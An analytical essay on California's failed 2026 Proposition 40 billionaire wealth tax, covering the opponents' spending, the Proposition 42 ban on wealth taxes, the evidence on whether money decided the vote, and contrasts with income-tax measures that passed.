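Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026. It generally excluded real estate, pensions and retirement accounts, according to the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*. A health-care workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, proposed the tax to replace the $100 billion in federal health funding that it expected the state to lose over five years. California's nonpartisan Legislative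 Analyst expected it to raise "tens of billions of dollars," possibly much less than the $100 billion the union wanted to replace.

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed the measure early on and tried to keep it off the ballot through private negotiations (Hwang 2026, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*). In June the union offered to accept a rate of 2% instead of 5%, but his office still called the tax fundamentally flawed.

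Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, was the largest opposing donor. Google's AI models and its stake in Anthropic make his wealth an AI fortune, although Google still earns most of its money from advertising. Other opposing donors included Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, the venture capitalist and early Google investor John Doerr, and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Not every owner of an AI fortune joined Brin. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who would have owed roughly $8 billion, said he was "perfectly fine with it." Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay in California for eight years and made a deal with Meta to help him pay without losing his stake, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026).

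Brin's side also put two measures on the ballot to cancel the tax, Propositions 41 and 42. Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2% in the count on 9 November, when the Associated Press called the race. They also rejected Proposition 41 but passed Proposition 42, which led by 2.6 percentage points with about 96% of votes counted, as Kiernan (2026) reports in *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes*. These figures may change slightly before the state's 11 December deadline for publishing certified results.

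Proposition 42 amends the state constitution to prohibit new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and other personal property, and it restricts retroactive taxes. Only another popular vote can undo it. Many Democratic leaders had said they wanted the wealthy to pay more but disliked how Proposition 40 was written. They can no longer pass a better version through the legislature, as Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) point out in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*. The ban is less of a legal obstacle for the union, which plans to try again in 2028, because Proposition 40 was itself a constitutional amendment. A new measure could repeal the ban and impose a tax with the same simple majority. But the union would have to persuade voters to give up what opponents of the tax had advertised as protection for their savings. The ban covers only state taxes, so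 Congress could still tax wealth.

### How much each side spent

Reports of the opponents' spending vary because they count different things, and some of the totals overlap.

| Amount | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| $33.5 million | Everything the campaign for Proposition 40 raised |
| $102 million | Brin's gifts to Building a Better California, the main opposing committee |
| $159 million | Billionaires' funding for Proposition 42 |
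| $333 million | Everything Building a Better California raised |
| $378.4 million | Very rich donors' gifts to all the efforts against the tax, including Propositions 41 and 42 |

The committee's total is ten times what the tax's supporters raised, and the donors' total is eleven times as much. The donors' total includes money for the countermeasures (Hong, 2026, *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*). Brin alone gave three times what the supporters raised.

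Robert Reich, the former labor secretary, had already argued in June, when Brin had spent $57 million, that this spending was the best case for a wealth tax. In AlterNet's *A billionaire just accidentally delivered the most compelling argument*, he accepts that one person can become richer without making anyone poorer, but says that when a few people gain political power, everyone else loses it. Brin was entitled to oppose a tax on himself, and the union spent money on the campaign too. But someone who cares about political equality can object to the difference in scale between Brin's spending and the union's, whether or not the money changed the result.

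The spending doesn't show that the donors expected it to be decisive. Leaving aside any other motive, a donation is worth making if:

increase in the chance of defeat > donation ÷ tax avoided

Brin was worth at least $260 billion in June, so he would have owed about $13 billion if California had successfully treated him as a resident. Spending $102 million was therefore worthwhile for him if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by 0.8 percentage points. For the donors and other billionaires together, who faced a $100 billion tax, spending $378.4 million was worthwhile if it raised that chance by about 0.4 points. If they had believed that spending could raise it by 20 points, they could have justified spending up to $20 billion. They may have spent less because extra advertising eventually stops working, because each hoped that the others would pay, or because they expected to win anyway.

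### Did the money defeat the tax?

Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns have more effect on ballot measures than on general elections for office. The best evidence comes from a 2008 experiment in Oregon, in which the political scientists Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton randomly chose which precincts would receive a group's mailings about several measures. Their results suggest that two of the measures would have passed if the group hadn't campaigned against them.

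Fewer than 3% of California voters would have had to switch sides to change the result on Proposition 40, and fewer than 1.5% on Proposition 42. Such a large campaign could plausibly have had an effect of that size. Kiernan describes a barrage of advertisements, texts and mailers warning that the billionaire tax was a step toward taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts. About 70% of voters aged 65 and over opposed the tax, while most of those under 30 supported it. This fits the theory that the warnings worked, though older voters might have opposed the tax anyway.

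The opponents' money also weakened the union's campaign before the advertising began. Kiernan reports that the rival measures forced the union to spend most of its available funds on gathering signatures, leaving it little to answer the attacks. Acemoglu and Robinson would recognize this tactic, since the union had a formal right to put its tax on the ballot but its opponents could make that right expensive to use.

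Polls are suggestive too. The Santa Clara's *California Voters Reject Prop. 40 Billionaire Tax* (2026), a republished CalMatters report, describes support for Proposition 40 falling shortly before the election while support for taxing billionaires in general was growing. Voters seem to have turned against this tax rather than the idea of taxing billionaires. But ballot measures often lose support as voters hear the arguments against them, including good ones.

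The political opposition was unusually broad. Besides Newsom, it included both parties' candidates for governor, the California Teachers Association, the state medical association and Planned Parenthood's California affiliates. The union's side accused billionaires of having "bought and paid for" some of these leaders but offered no evidence in the voter guide, and several groups had their own reasons to oppose the measure. For example, opponents said schools would lose $3 billion a year because the measure exempted its revenue from rules that guarantee them a share of the budget.

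Other features of the design gave opponents material as well:

- The money would come once, while the need for health care would continue.
- The legislature could amend the measure without another vote, so opponents could claim that it might later apply to everyone.
- The rate applied to a person's whole fortune rather than the part above $1 billion, as the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* explains. Someone with $2 billion would have owed $100 million instead of $50 million.
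- The residency date was already months in the past when people voted.

That date was meant to stop billionaires from escaping the tax by moving, but those who left could still take their future income tax payments elsewhere. Brin and his co-founder Larry Page had both started cutting ties with the state. Opponents cited a study by Stanford economists that put the overall loss to California at $25 billion. The Legislative Analyst thought departures and similar responses would probably cost the state less than $1 billion a year. At that rate, California would take more than 25 years to lose $25 billion in income tax, after collecting tens of billions from the wealth tax. Voters who feared a large net loss were probably too pessimistic, unless the courts blocked most of the tax after the billionaires had left.

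These explanations overlap. Newsom's main objection was that rich people would leave, and the influence that prospect gives them over a governor is a form of structural power. Donors then paid to spread his warnings. Yet Newsom may also have been giving honest advice about a state budget that depends heavily on a few taxpayers. Money could easily account for the narrow victory of Proposition 42. For Proposition 40, the governor's opposition and the measure's design are plausible enough as alternative explanations that the result can't show how much the money mattered.

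### The taxes on high incomes that passed

Voters in California, Washington and Colorado supported higher taxes on the rich on the same day. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that Californians indefinitely extended a tax increase on high incomes, and that spending on the Washington and Colorado measures was tiny compared with spending on Proposition 40. The table adds two earlier California votes.

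| Vote | Tax | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, 2016 | Extend higher rates on income over $250,000 | Passed, 63% to 37% |
| California, 2022 | Extra 1.75% on income over $2 million | Failed, 42% to 58% |
| California, 2026 | Extend higher rates on income over $371,000 | Passed |
| Washington, 2026 | Keep a new 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million | Kept, 58% to 42% |
| Colorado, 2026 | Graduated income tax, with 8.4% on income over $1 million | Passed |
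| California, 2026 | One-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth | Failed, 47% to 53% |

In *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, Walters (2026) sees the defeat of the wealth tax as part of voters' long habit of rejecting or limiting taxes. This habit can't fully explain the defeat, because the same voters approved a tax on high incomes.

The contrast fits Winters's theory well. A tax on income over $371,000 falls on surgeons and lawyers as well as billionaires. Owners of the largest fortunes have much less reason to fight it than to fight a tax on their shares. On this reading, voters can tax the affluent but meet organized resistance when they try to tax the largest fortunes.

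The votes differed in more than spending. Californians were renewing an existing tax, with the money going to education. In Washington the governor had endorsed the tax and signed it into law, and voters kept it even after Howard Schultz, the longtime head of Starbucks, announced that he was moving to Florida. Newsom also opposed California's 2022 measure. It lost by more than Proposition 40 did, although the ride-hailing company Lyft had spent tens of millions of dollars supporting it. In these votes, the governor's position predicts the outcome about as well as spending does.

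### Acting before fortunes grow further

If wealth brings power, waiting should make a wealth tax harder to pass. A fortune growing at 12% a year doubles in about six years, so a society that delays the tax may face much richer opponents. This is a natural conclusion from Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and the problem seems especially urgent for AI fortunes.

Delay matters little for campaign money, because the owners can already afford as much as they want. Supporters put the wealth of California's billionaires at $2 trillion, and the whole campaign against the tax cost about 0.02% of that. Doubling their wealth would give them more to protect but would hardly change their ability to fund a campaign. Delay matters more for structural power. If taxes on AI shares fund a growing part of California's budget, a future governor will have more reason than Newsom did to fear that billionaires will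 leave.

Trying to pass a wealth tax too early can also make a later one harder to pass. Before 2026, California's legislature could have considered a tax on financial assets, but the attempt to pass one by popular vote ended in a constitutional ban. Wesley Hussey, a political scientist at California State University, Sacramento, doubts that supporters will see such a favorable electorate again soon: "This was the time to pass something that was pretty lefty and progressive." The age gap gives supporters some hope, if today's young voters keep their views once they have retirement savings.

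### What would show that owners have a veto

Owners of large fortunes would have a veto over wealth taxes if they could defeat even a well-designed tax that started out popular. Proposition 40 is weak evidence of such a veto, because 47% of voters supported it despite the campaign spending, the governor's opposition and the measure's flaws. It would be much stronger evidence if a tax with a clear and lasting majority in the polls, the governor's backing and no disputed residency date still lost after a similar campaign.

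Researchers could also test the effect of money directly by checking whether support fell most in the areas where opponents advertised most. If it did, and those areas had previously been similar to the rest of the state, that would be good evidence that the campaign changed votes. Randomly assigned mailings, as in Oregon, would provide stronger evidence. Neither method would detect influence over which taxes reach the ballot. Evidence of that would be cases where politicians supported a wealth tax in private and dropped it after donors threatened to fund an opponent or leave the state.

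If a tax on large fortunes passed even once over determined opposition, that would show that their owners don't have an absolute veto. Washington's tax on high incomes isn't such a case, because it left large fortunes mostly untouched and its opponents spent comparatively little. If the union returns in 2028 with a tax that again threatens billions of dollars of Brin's wealth, and wins, that would show that owners have no veto in California, though they may still have far more influence than anyone else.
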